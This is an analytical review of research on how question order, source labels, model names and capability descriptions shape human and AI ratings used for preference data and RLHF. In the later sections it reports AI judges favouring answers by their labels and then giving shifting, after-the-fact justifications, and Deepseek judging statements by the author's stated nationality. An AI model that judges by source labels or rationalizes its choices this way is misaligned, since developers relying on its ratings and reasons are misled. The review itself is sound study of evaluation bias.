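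The models mostly gave the same labels when rerun with the same design (median kappa 0.91), but agreement fell to a median kappa of 0.76 when the design changed. A developer who only reran the same design would miss most of this instability.

To compare the models with people, Reiter and colleagues used the six designs without a confidence question, because the human forms had none. For offensive language, the standard deviation of label rates across designs was 4.6 points among the models and 3.3 among people, or 1.4 times as large. For hate speech, it was 5.1 points against 2.7, or 1.9 times as large. The comparison is rough because the models and people were not given the same set of designs.

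The effects also differed in direction between people and models. When asked for both labels together, people marked offensive language about 6 points less often, but the models marked it 2.7 points more often when offensive language came first. Subtracting one joint order's reported effect from the other's gives the effect of order alone. On average, the models marked hate speech 3.0 points more often when offensive language came first, whereas people marked it less often.

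The models varied widely around that average. Putting offensive language first raised Mistral Large 3's hate-speech rate by 11.3 points compared with the opposite order, but lowered Mistral Medium 3.5's by 4.9 points. For GPT-5.4 the difference was only 1.0 point. Testing a form on one language model is therefore weak evidence of how another will respond to it, and weaker evidence of how people will. Reiter and colleagues did not train anything on the models' labels, so their experiment does not show whether these differences would affect a trained system.

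### Asking about a quality and a preference together

Forms for rating chatbot answers often ask about specific qualities as well as overall preference. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), these two questions may have interfered with each other. In the study, 100 university students compared AI-written answers with answers that people had posted on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For each pair, the students said which answer looked more like the work of a real user and which they would prefer to like or endorse. Both questions appeared on the same page, with the human-likeness question first. The researchers randomized the order of the answers and did not tell the students which one was AI-written.

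The students often preferred the answer that seemed less human. In 134 comparisons with ordinary AI answers, a majority judged the AI answer more human-like in 6.7% of cases but preferred it in 60.4%. The researchers had also revised some AI answers to remove excessive explanation. A majority judged these more human-like in 31.1% of comparisons and preferred them in 67.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two judgments are not identical, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out priming because they asked for both judgments in one interface.

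The bias could have hurt or helped the AI answers. The first question may have made human-likeness more important to the students when they chose which answer to endorse, in which case they would have liked the AI answers even more without that question. But the instructions told them to treat the two judgments as separate, so some may have put human-likeness aside when stating a preference. The AI answers would then have done worse without the first question. All 100 students judged every pair, which makes the majorities stable, but they all saw both questions. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required showing some students, such as half of them, only the preference question.

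The finding that the two judgments can differ is fairly reliable, at least for people who answer both questions. The 60.4% and 67.4% figures are less reliable as estimates of what people would prefer if nobody had asked them about human-likeness.

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, uses a different question order. Participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in an AI model. They then chatted with several models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they rated their favourite of the first responses on specific qualities and said how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

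*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings by 1,396 people. PRISM had randomized the order of the qualities in its opening survey of general priorities, and a quality's position changed its average importance score by at most 1.4 points out of 100, with no significant effect overall. But every participant completed the survey before rating any responses, so the data cannot show whether taking the survey changed those ratings.

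If the survey did affect ratings, it did not confine people's attention to the qualities it named. Length, which the survey had not mentioned, was the measured feature most strongly linked to ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer tended to be rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who had given a quality a higher priority favoured responses with text features meant to represent it, such as caveats to represent safety. On average, they found no clear sign of this. But the features were poor measures of what people perceived, so this is only weak evidence against an effect of the survey.

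The participants' written comments raise a similar difficulty. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings. They may have preferred short answers all along, or writing the complaint may have made them notice length more the next time. The data cannot separate a lasting preference from this kind of context effect.

PRISM asked for the overall rating first, so the questions about that particular response could not affect it. The rating could, however, influence the later answers. People's reasons for choosing a response closely matched how well they thought it had performed on the same quality, but had little connection with the text features Chen and colleagues measured. The reasons may accurately report what people perceived, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have partly reconstructed them after choosing.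 Asking about qualities first, as NVIDIA does, could instead bias the overall rating.

### From tweets to preference data

The tweet experiments resemble preference rating in that paid raters answer several related questions about the same text, often with no correct answer. Eckman and colleagues add that human feedback, like many surveys, often asks for the rater's own opinion. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the structure of a form can change raters' answers even when everyone has read the same definitions and examples.

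The size of the effects does not carry over to comparisons, because deciding whether a text is hateful differs from deciding which of two texts is better. Suppose a rater judges one tweet to be 4.5 out of 10 for hatefulness and another to be 6. If the rater calls anything above 5 hate speech, only the second tweet gets the label. If a change in the form lowers that cut-off to 4, both tweets get it and the measured rate doubles. But the rater would pick the second tweet as more hateful in either case. Much of what Kern and colleagues measured could be a change in the cut-off, which would not affect comparisons.

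The results apply better to judgments of single answers, such as a safety flag or a score from 1 to 5. The effect could return in preference data built from such scores if raters scored the two answers in a pair after different questions or at different points in a session.

When raters compare outputs directly, the main concern is that question order could change how much weight they give each quality. Raters in the tweet studies did not have to trade one quality against another, so we can't tell from those studies how often such a change would alter a choice. It is also unclear whether question order affects ratings of chatbot answers more or less than ratings of tweets. A long answer gives raters more to base a judgment on, which should weaken the effect of any one earlier question. But it also contains more than they can keep in mind, so they could rely more on the quality they were just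 asked about.

The trained models also differ. Kern and colleagues' classifiers only sorted existing tweets, and the experiments did not include the further step of using a reward model to train a language model.

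## Telling raters who or what wrote the answer

A source label tells raters who or what produced an output. The label may be false, and raters usually cannot check it. To measure its effect, researchers put different labels on the same text and show the versions to comparable groups of raters. Comparing labelled AI texts with labelled human texts would not isolate the label's effect, because the texts themselves may differ in quality.

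### How a label can change a judgment

Raters can use a label as a shortcut. For example, someone who cannot tell whether medical advice is sound may rely on their opinion of its author. Haverals and Martin (2026) found a possible sign of this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, where people comparing literary passages took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them.

A label can also affect what readers compare a text with. Readers who believe an AI wrote it may think of other AI texts they have seen. Under the inclusion/exclusion model, they may treat the new text as one more example, so that it takes on the reputation of AI writing, or they may compare it with the others and find it surprisingly good. People may instead compare everything with human writing by default. *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, a study of short-form content, fits this idea. Labeling content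 "human-made" made no meaningful difference compared with no label, while labeling it "AI-generated" made people value it less, apparently because they thought less effort had gone into it.

Group loyalty would produce the opposite pattern, with a human label raising ratings because people favour their own kind. According to the literature review in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), Zhang and Gosline (2023) found that people rated content more highly when they believed human experts had written it, while knowing that AI was involved made little difference. This fits group loyalty, but the label credited experts, so the gain may instead reflect respect for expertise.

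Finally, a label can affect where people look. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, tracked the eyes of 40 people without medical backgrounds as they read answers to health questions. Participants looked at the label more often when the answer was credited to a human, and at the answer more often when it was labelled "AI-Generated". This is consistent with an AI label prompting closer reading, but eye movements can't show whether someone is looking for mistakes.

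How a label affects ratings matters when two answers carry the same label. In NVIDIA's project, for example, raters know that both answers come from AI models. If raters use the label as a shortcut or respond to it out of group loyalty, neither answer should benefit. If the label makes them read more closely, it could still change their choice, because they would be more likely to notice faults that are easy to miss, and one answer may have more of these.

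### True, false and missing labels

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* used 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "What started WWII?" and "Why do bugs fly into lights?". Each question had one human answer and one from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. The 846 participants each saw five questions and picked the better answer to each one. A randomly chosen 401 of them were told which answer came from a human and which from an AI model.

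Participants who did not know the source chose the human answer 29% of the time, and those who knew chose it 33% of the time. People who knew the source still preferred the AI answer in two-thirds of cases, although the title suggests a reversal. The AI answers were longer on average, which may partly explain why people liked them. Length cannot explain the effect of the label, though, because both groups saw answers from the same pool.

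The four-point effect is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The researchers grouped the data by gender to calculate their margins of error, but that gives only two or three groups, too few for the method to be reliable. A simple test that treats all 3,779 choices as independent gives a statistic of about 2.4, not far above the usual threshold of 2. Each person made several choices, and accounting for that would probably lower the statistic.

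Haverals and Martin used false labels as well as true ones. They took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people compared five pairs each and chose the passage that better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some saw no labels. Others saw one passage labelled "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other labelled "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", with the labels either correct or swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

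| Labels shown | People choosing the AI passage | AI judges choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The main result is the difference between true and reversed labels, which is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for the AI judges. It combines the harm from calling a passage AI-generated with the benefit from calling it human. With true labels, people chose the AI passage 7.5 points less often than with no labels, and this is the figure to compare with the four-point effect for the Quora and Stack Overflow answers.

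Some of the effect on people may come from Queneau's fame, since the human label named him as the author. Haverals and Martin got similar results with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested these only on the AI judges, so it is unknown how much people would have favoured an unnamed human author.

The participants did not simply follow the labels. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labeled as human-written. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them more forgiving of a broken rule they could check. The AI judges, by contrast, chose GPT-4's version more often when the labels were reversed, in 23 of 36 runs compared with 11 of 38 with true labels.

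Sun and colleagues measured trust rather than preference. Each of their 40 participants read 12 answers, some by health professionals and some by GPT-4o, and rated them from 1 to 5 on items such as credibility and reliability. In half of the conditions, the label misstated whether a professional or an AI had written the answer, and no participant saw the same answer under both labels.

| Who wrote the answer | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
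|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Across GPT-4o's and the professionals' answers, trust averaged 3.80 with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label. The actual author made a bigger difference, in the opposite direction, as trust averaged 3.85 for GPT-4o's answers and 3.62 for the professionals'. Raters trusted GPT-4o's answers more even when both labels were true. The size of the label effect is somewhat unclear, because the paper gives a standardized effect of 0.39 in its text and 0.23 in its results table.

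In all three experiments, an AI label made people less favourable to a text, but the effect was modest. True labels did not make people clearly prefer the human texts in any of the experiments.

### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in a meta-analysis of reactions to AI. In their published analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, the average response to AI is 0.21 standard deviations below the response to a human alternative. But the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere in an estimated range from −1.20 to +0.78, from a very strong penalty to a strong preference for AI. The data include responses to robots, assistants and decision-making algorithms as well as labelled texts, so the average is a poor estimate of how a label would change a rating, and the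 variation is more informative.

People penalized AI when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27) but not when it was a non-expert (0.01), which suggests that some of the apparent preference for humans is a preference for expertise. The penalty was also about twice as large in studies where each person saw both the AI and the human version (−0.38) as in studies where each person saw only one (−0.19). Preference raters see two answers together, so the larger figure may be the better estimate when one answer is labeled as human and the other as AI.

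The penalty has also become smaller, averaging −0.12 in results published from 2020 onwards. For people's beliefs, as opposed to their feelings or behaviour, the average is 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. All these figures compare different studies, which may also differ in other ways.

In the meta-analysis, the penalty was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Haverals and Martin, however, cite earlier research in which people favoured algorithms for objective forecasting but avoided them in subjective areas. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, a separate meta-analysis, found an overall bias against AI art but also large unexplained differences between studies.

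The penalty for AI involvement has been most consistent in creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) covers 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, and 14 of the experiments found a significant effect, according to a summary titled *The authenticity penalty*. Readers marked a text down just as much when they believed a person had written it with AI as when they believed AI had written it alone. They marked texts down even when these were award-winning stories by human authors.

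In one of these experiments, the researchers asked some participants to judge the writing as art and others to judge objective qualities such as coherence and logic. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that the penalty for writing labeled as AI-generated was no weaker in the second group. Adding questions about specific qualities to a rating form may therefore not stop a label from biasing the ratings.

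The researchers attribute most of the penalty to authenticity, because readers who believed AI was involved found the writing less authentic, and those who found it less authentic rated it lower. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because a reader who already dislikes a text for another reason may also call it inauthentic.

Political messages gave a different result. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the source. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judged accuracy or willingness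 to share the message. The AI label also called the model an expert, which may have offset a penalty for being AI.

The effect of a label also depends on what else people see. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, humans wrote all the Airbnb profiles, but some participants believed that AI had written them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this belief lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The paper also notes that when only some items carry a warning about disputed content, people find the other items more credible. Labelling only some answers could therefore change the ratings of the unlabelled ones too.

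### Labels that name a particular model

Most preference data compare one AI output with another. A rater making these comparisons is more likely to learn that one answer is from Claude and the other from Gemini than that one is from a human. The experiments on people described so far provide little evidence about this situation.

Some of them did name a product. GPT-4 appeared on the labels in the literary experiment, and *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports on students who rated exam questions labelled "ChatGPT-generated" or "human-authored". The students rated the questions labelled as ChatGPT's slightly lower for relevance and wording, although every average fell between 5.4 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Both experiments compared the product only with a human author, so neither can show whether people would favour one model's name over another's.

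Model names could affect ratings more or less than human and AI labels do. A rater who uses one chatbot every day may have strong opinions about it and its rivals, while a rater who knows nothing about either model may ignore the names. An average over all raters could also hide large effects if some favour one company and others favour its competitor. Testing this on people would require the same kind of experiment, with the names swapped between identical answers.

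### When raters guess the source

Raters can form a belief about the source without any label. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had 19 people with experience of language models identify human and AI texts in nine languages. The participants were right 87.6% of the time on average, whereas many earlier studies found near-chance accuracy. They often recognized human texts by their concrete details and varied style, and AI texts by their tidy formatting and formulaic structure.

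Ten of these annotators also said which texts they preferred. They tended to favour human texts in the collections where they could easily recognize them, but preferred AI texts at least two-thirds of the time in the collections where they found this harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are biased towards human writing once they recognize it.

Differences in quality could produce the same pattern. The annotators described AI-written student essays as wordy and shallow, and such faults would make a text both easier to recognize and less enjoyable to read. A comparison on Russian news partly avoids this problem because three people judged the same collection of texts. The one who identified every human text correctly preferred human writing, while the two who were less accurate preferred AI writing. But with only three people, personal taste could easily explain the difference.

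Other results suggest that recognition is not the main cause. Annotators could identify nearly all the answers from the Chinese website Zhihu, yet three out of four preferred the AI answers when the questions concerned emotions. Some of the human answers were unkind. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others compared popular Reddit advice on self-discipline with advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They identified the AI advice as AI more readily, but ranked it higher. The students in the previous section who compared forum answers also often preferred the answer they had judged less human.

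Many readers will not notice AI involvement. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), unlabeled AI-altered posts did not differ significantly in trust from unlabeled human ones. Suspecting AI use may also affect trust less than knowing about it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 earlier experiments with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not participants had already suspected it.

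A rater who works on preference data every day may learn to recognize particular models by their style, such as a recurring opening or frequent bullet points, even when the names are hidden. To measure how these guesses affect ratings, researchers would have to change which model raters suspect wrote the text without changing the text itself.

### Is the source legitimate evidence?

An answer's source can be evidence of its quality, so not every effect of a label is a bias. If AI answers in some field contain more errors than human ones, a rater who cannot check the facts has good reason to trust the AI answers less.

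How much a source label should affect a rater's confidence depends on what the rater can find out from the text. Suppose 10% of human answers and 20% of AI answers in a field contain a serious error. A rater who checks nothing should be 90% confident that a human answer is sound and 80% confident that an AI answer is. Now suppose the rater checks the answer and can spot three-quarters of such errors. If the rater finds none, the probability that a human answer is sound rises to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25), or about 97%. For an AI answer it rises to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25), or about 94%.

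The gap has shrunk from ten points to three, and a perfect check would remove it. A label is therefore most useful as evidence to raters who are least able to judge the answer themselves. The calculation also works only if the rater has the right error rates. If AI answers in the field are more accurate than human ones, an AI label should count in an answer's favour.

Some readers do seem to reason about how a text was written. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy, though only a third as much as labelling it false. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, with no human supervision. It is sensible to doubt a headline written that way, but the label also lowered ratings of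 true headlines by human journalists, because readers wrongly assumed that AI had written them.

Labels can also make people worse at judging accuracy. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of posts on subjects such as heart health and food safety. Some posts carried the notice "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI." The notice made true posts less credible to participants but often made false ones more credible. If participants had taken the notice only as a warning of possible errors, both kinds of post should have lost credibility.

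Accountability is another reason to care about the source. A doctor who gives bad advice can face consequences, and a patient may reasonably consider this when deciding whether to follow the advice. Readers of a memoir or an apology can also reasonably value authenticity, because who wrote the words is part of what makes them worth reading.

Whether the source is relevant to a rating therefore depends on the question. Accountability matters if the form asks which adviser a patient should rely on, but not if it asks which text explains a treatment more clearly. Preference raters usually judge the text, and training a model on their choices can change how it writes but cannot make it accountable. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, participants only had to decide which passage better matched a style, so the 13.7-point effect is hard to defend as a response to evidence. Some may have reasoned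 that a famous stylist had probably done the job well, but they could compare the two passages themselves.

### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Source labels also influence AI judges, which have no obvious reason to be loyal to humans. All 13 models in the literary experiment favoured passages labelled as human, each more strongly than people did on average. Haverals and Martin then had 14 models compare Queneau's version with passages that they or the other models had written. The models chose the AI passage 39.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 65.7% when they were reversed. This 25.8-point difference shows that the effect was not limited to GPT-4's writing.

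The judges' explanations also changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney passage uses heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's relies mainly on slang. With true labels, the AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs, and Mistral Medium 3 criticized it as "standard English with occasional slang". With reversed labels, they chose that same version in 35 of 39 runs, and Mistral Medium 3 called it "more natural and less forced".

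Across 5,846 such pairs of judgments, reversing the labels changed the winner in 32.5%. When a judge discussed under both sets of labels whether the passages followed the rules of the style, it switched to using that argument for the other passage 30.1% of the time. Judges switched their arguments about clarity only 9.0% of the time. Since the models chose first and explained afterwards, the explanations may be justifications rather than the real reasons. A developer who asks an AI judge for reasons could still get a convincing argument for whichever answer has the favoured label.

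The effect also appears in ratings of health answers. Sun and colleagues gave their health answers to eight AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every judge gave higher trust ratings to answers labelled as human, and most of the differences were significant. They also looked inside several openly available models, which gave more attention per word to the label than to the answer. However, a meaningless placeholder label received the most attention, so attention to a label does not by itself indicate trust in the source.

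AI judges also respond to model names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post on each of ten topics. The three models then chose the best post on each topic with no labels, true labels or false labels.

Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18.5% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels but only 11.3% under its own name. In general, posts were chosen more often when labeled as Claude's and less often when labeled as Gemini's, regardless of which model wrote them.

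Changing the labels moved the share of votes by up to 50 points, but moved scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12. Both can be true because a small change in scores can reverse a close choice. The figures are rough because they come from only 30 posts, and they apply to three particular models. They are not an estimate of how human raters would respond to the same names.

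Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 controversial topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 assessments. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person of unspecified nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name.

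When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Crediting the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most for Deepseek, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, it fell 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. On the war in Gaza, however, Deepseek agreed slightly more with statements credited to Chinese people. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that most of the models also agreed slightly less with a statement when it was credited to another AI.

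In one example, Deepseek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It wrote that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. This suggests that the model used the nationality label as information about what the author ought to believe, which has no bearing on whether the statement is right. Germani and Spitale measured agreement rather than quality, so their figures do not show how often a label would change which of two answers a judge prefers.

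It is not clear where these biases come from. Haverals and Martin suspect that models learn to favour human authors partly from the human preferences used in RLHF, but their experiments did not test this. They also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the text models learn from may often mention AI writing alongside criticism of it. A model could then acquire the bias before RLHF begins.

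## Telling raters how capable the model is

Capability framing is any information about a model's ability that raters receive before they rate. A label such as "GPT-5" also suggests how good the answer will be to someone who follows AI. NVIDIA's guidelines for raters include a warning that the models may be unable to open web pages.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an online article. One answer summarizes it fluently, and the other explains that the model cannot open links. A rater who thinks the model can read web pages will probably prefer the summary, while a rater who has been warned that it can't will suspect that the model invented the summary. The warning helps the rater notice a fault. Telling raters that a model is "state of the art" doesn't direct them to anything in the answer, and may only lead them to expect a good answer.

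### A road beside a cliff

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people's preferences depend on how capable they believe the AI is. Their example is a choice between a short road beside a cliff and a longer, safer road. Raters may all want a quick trip without a crash, but those who think the car drives well will prefer the short road, and those who think it drives badly will prefer the long one.

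Suppose that arriving by the cliff road is worth 3, arriving by the long road is worth 2, and going over the cliff is worth −17. If the chance of a crash on the cliff road is p, that road is worth 3(1 − p) − 17p on average, or 3 − 20p. A trusting rater who believes the risk is 1% values the cliff road at 2.8, and a wary rater who believes it is 10% values it at 1. If these values replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, the trusting rater picks the cliff road 69% of the time and the wary rater 27%.

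The usual models of preference leave out this difference. In one, raters add up the rewards in the behaviour they see, so a cliff drive that happened to end safely would count as 3 and beat the long road, however risky it was. In another, raters judge each move by its optimal state-action value, the total future reward the agent could expect after that move if it did everything else perfectly. A perfect driver never goes over the edge, so the cliff road wins again. In the belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues, raters instead judge a move by what they think this particular agent can do.

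Training can go wrong when raters either overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. For example, if raters believe a self-driving car is more skilled than it is, the car will learn to take a short road along a cliff that it can't drive safely. If they underestimate its skill, it will learn to take a longer road unnecessarily.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a wrong belief can cost:

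J(actual) ≥ J(ideal) − d/(1 − g)

J is the trained agent's expected total reward. J(actual) is its value after training on preferences from raters with their actual beliefs about the agent, and J(ideal) is its value if those raters had ideal beliefs. The error in the raters' beliefs is d. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A loss of d at every step adds up to d + gd + g²d + …, which equals d/(1 − g). With d = 0.5 and g = 0.9, the loss is at most 5.

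The guarantee gets weaker when the distant future matters more. With the same error and g = 0.99, the limit is 50. That limit is a maximum, and a wrong belief may do no harm at all. In the example above, the cliff road is the better choice whenever the risk is below 5%, so a rater who believes the risk is 1% when it is 4% overvalues the cliff road by 0.6 but still makes the right choice.

The researchers then tested the idea in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square. They separately varied how error-prone the agent was and how error-prone the simulated raters believed it was. Assuming a flawless agent often led to worse results than believing the truth. But when the agent's true error level was 0.1, raters who believed it was 0.0 produced an agent that scored 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters with the correct belief.

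That exception is hard to explain if the correct belief is ideal, because no other belief should then do better. Perhaps learning from a limited set of preferences adds its own errors, which can outweigh the benefit of a correct belief when the agent is already nearly flawless. Correcting raters' beliefs seems to help usually, but not always.

### The driving experiment

The theory matters in practice only if people's preferences depend on such beliefs and something a developer shows them can change those beliefs. To find out, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to study driving preferences. One group watched a video of a car driving safely, another watched one of a car driving unsafely, and a control group watched no video. The researchers kept 146 people and analysed 46 in each group.

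The safe-video and unsafe-video groups had different preferences (p = 0.015). The effect was moderate for a short video, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we repeatedly drew one person from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group would have the higher score 31 percentage points more often than the lower score.

Neither group differed detectably from the control group (p = 0.229 and 0.847), so it is unclear whether the safe video made people bolder, the unsafe one made them more cautious, or both had a small effect. With 46 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed smaller effects of a single video.

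The main result is weakened because the analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and people stated their confidence after the video. Suppose the unsafe video changed nobody's preference but made cautious people more confident. More cautious people in that group would then have passed the filter, creating a difference between the groups. Random assignment doesn't keep groups comparable once researchers select answers by something the video may have affected.

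The other feature is that only the two video groups were asked about the car's skills. This cannot explain the difference between those groups, since both answered the question. But the question may have strengthened the videos' effect by making people put their opinion of the car into words just before they stated their preferences, much as a question about marriage makes people think of it when they judge their lives. Showing raters a demonstration without asking them about it might have a smaller effect.

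The experiment provides some direct evidence that information about ability can change preferences, which makes it more relevant to RLHF than evidence about trust or satisfaction. The study was about driving, so applying its result to text is an inference. A rater can usually judge a poem without knowing how able its author is, but beliefs about ability should matter more when the output is a plan or one step in a longer task. For example, if an AI agent can fix a bug with a small patch or by rewriting the whole program, a rater who trusts its ability may be more likely to prefer the rewrite than one who doesn't. The driving study did not include a choice of this kind.

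### True and false descriptions of a chatbot

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested capability framing on 162 people, who each worked with one of six chatbot models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and three Claude models. Before starting, participants saw a page with a model's name, release year, knowledge cutoff and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to other models in the same family. The page described the model they would actually use for a third of participants (matched), a better model for another third (oversold) and a worse one for the rest (undersold).

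Participants then worked with the chatbot on three tasks, always in the same order. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of letters, such as "Your Orientation Lacks Direction" for YOLD. The best entry in each task earned $10. Before and after the session, participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use together on one scale, and its intelligence on another. The table gives the ratings from before the session.

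| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) | Models they then used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 | Two-thirds weakest, one-third middle |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 | Equal thirds |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 | Two-thirds best, one-third middle |

The oversold group expected more than the undersold group on both scales. For intelligence, most of the gap came from the undersold group's low ratings. The oversold group's average was only 0.13 above that of the matched group, which was given a truthful description, and that difference could easily be chance.

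The page may not have caused these differences. The description of the procedure says that participants filled in the first survey before they saw the page, but the results section treats their answers as if they had already seen it. If the survey did come first, the gaps must have arisen by chance when the researchers assigned people to groups. Chance would produce a gap in rated intelligence this large in only about one experiment in a thousand (p = 0.0009), and the three groups also line up on both scales in the order expected if participants had already seen the pages. It is much more likely that the survey followed the page and that the description of the procedure has the order wrong. A published record of when each participant completed each step would settle the question.

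After the tasks, ratings fell in the oversold group, rose in the undersold group, and fell slightly in the matched group. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close, so users were still partly rating the description. They report how much each group's ratings changed but not the final averages, and they do not test whether a gap remained. At one point they write that oversold users rated models "more favorably before use and less favorably after", which could mean that the gap reversed.

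They also found that ratings changed more when the page was further from the truth. This does not show that the effect lasted, because we would expect the same pattern if experience had completely removed the page's effect. Suppose an inflated page adds half a point to the first rating and nothing to the last. The rating will then fall by half a point more than it would have with a truthful page, and a more inflated page will produce a bigger fall.

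The groups are also hard to compare because they used different mixes of models, as the last column of the table shows. The best model in a family can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold, so the oversold group mostly used weak models and the undersold group mostly used strong ones. The oversold group's ratings may have fallen partly because its chatbots were worse. Morabito and colleagues adjusted for the true model when they related the size of the change to the size of the misdescription, but not when they compared the groups directly.

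The same problem affects their findings on behaviour. On the letters task, oversold users sent the most messages, which were also the shortest and closest together, while undersold users wrote longer messages and built more on the model's ideas. The researchers think the oversold users kept trying again because they weren't getting what they wanted from the model. People using a weaker model might do that whatever they had read about it beforehand.

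The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the work. GPT-5's quality scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the true model. They rose by 0.14 for each step up in how favourable the description was, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile effect. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the true value could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.38, and the top of that range is close to the 0.44 gain from a better model.

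The paper's title is based mostly on a further analysis of what made impressions change. Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted the change in both ratings, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence. The quality of the participant's work did not predict the change in either rating. Participants who became more confident in working with the chatbot also raised their ratings.

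Some of the link with expectations would appear even if final ratings depended only on the work, because someone who begins with low expectations is more likely to find that the model exceeded them and also has more room to raise their rating. Morabito and colleagues reply that they measured the two at different times and on different scales, but both measures still depend on where the rater started.

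The lack of a measured link between users' impressions and quality is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the quality scores were noisy, and noise makes a real relationship look smaller. The scores' average correlation with human ratings was 0.30, about the same as the correlation between one human and another, and for the letters task it was only 0.16. The results suggest that users' impressions are a poor measure of how well they worked with a model, but they don't show that the model's performance has no influence on those impressions.

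### Expectations on public leaderboards

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, which in their view "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their experiment cannot support this, because participants used a single model, thought they knew which one it was, and gave their general impression of it rather than comparing two answers.

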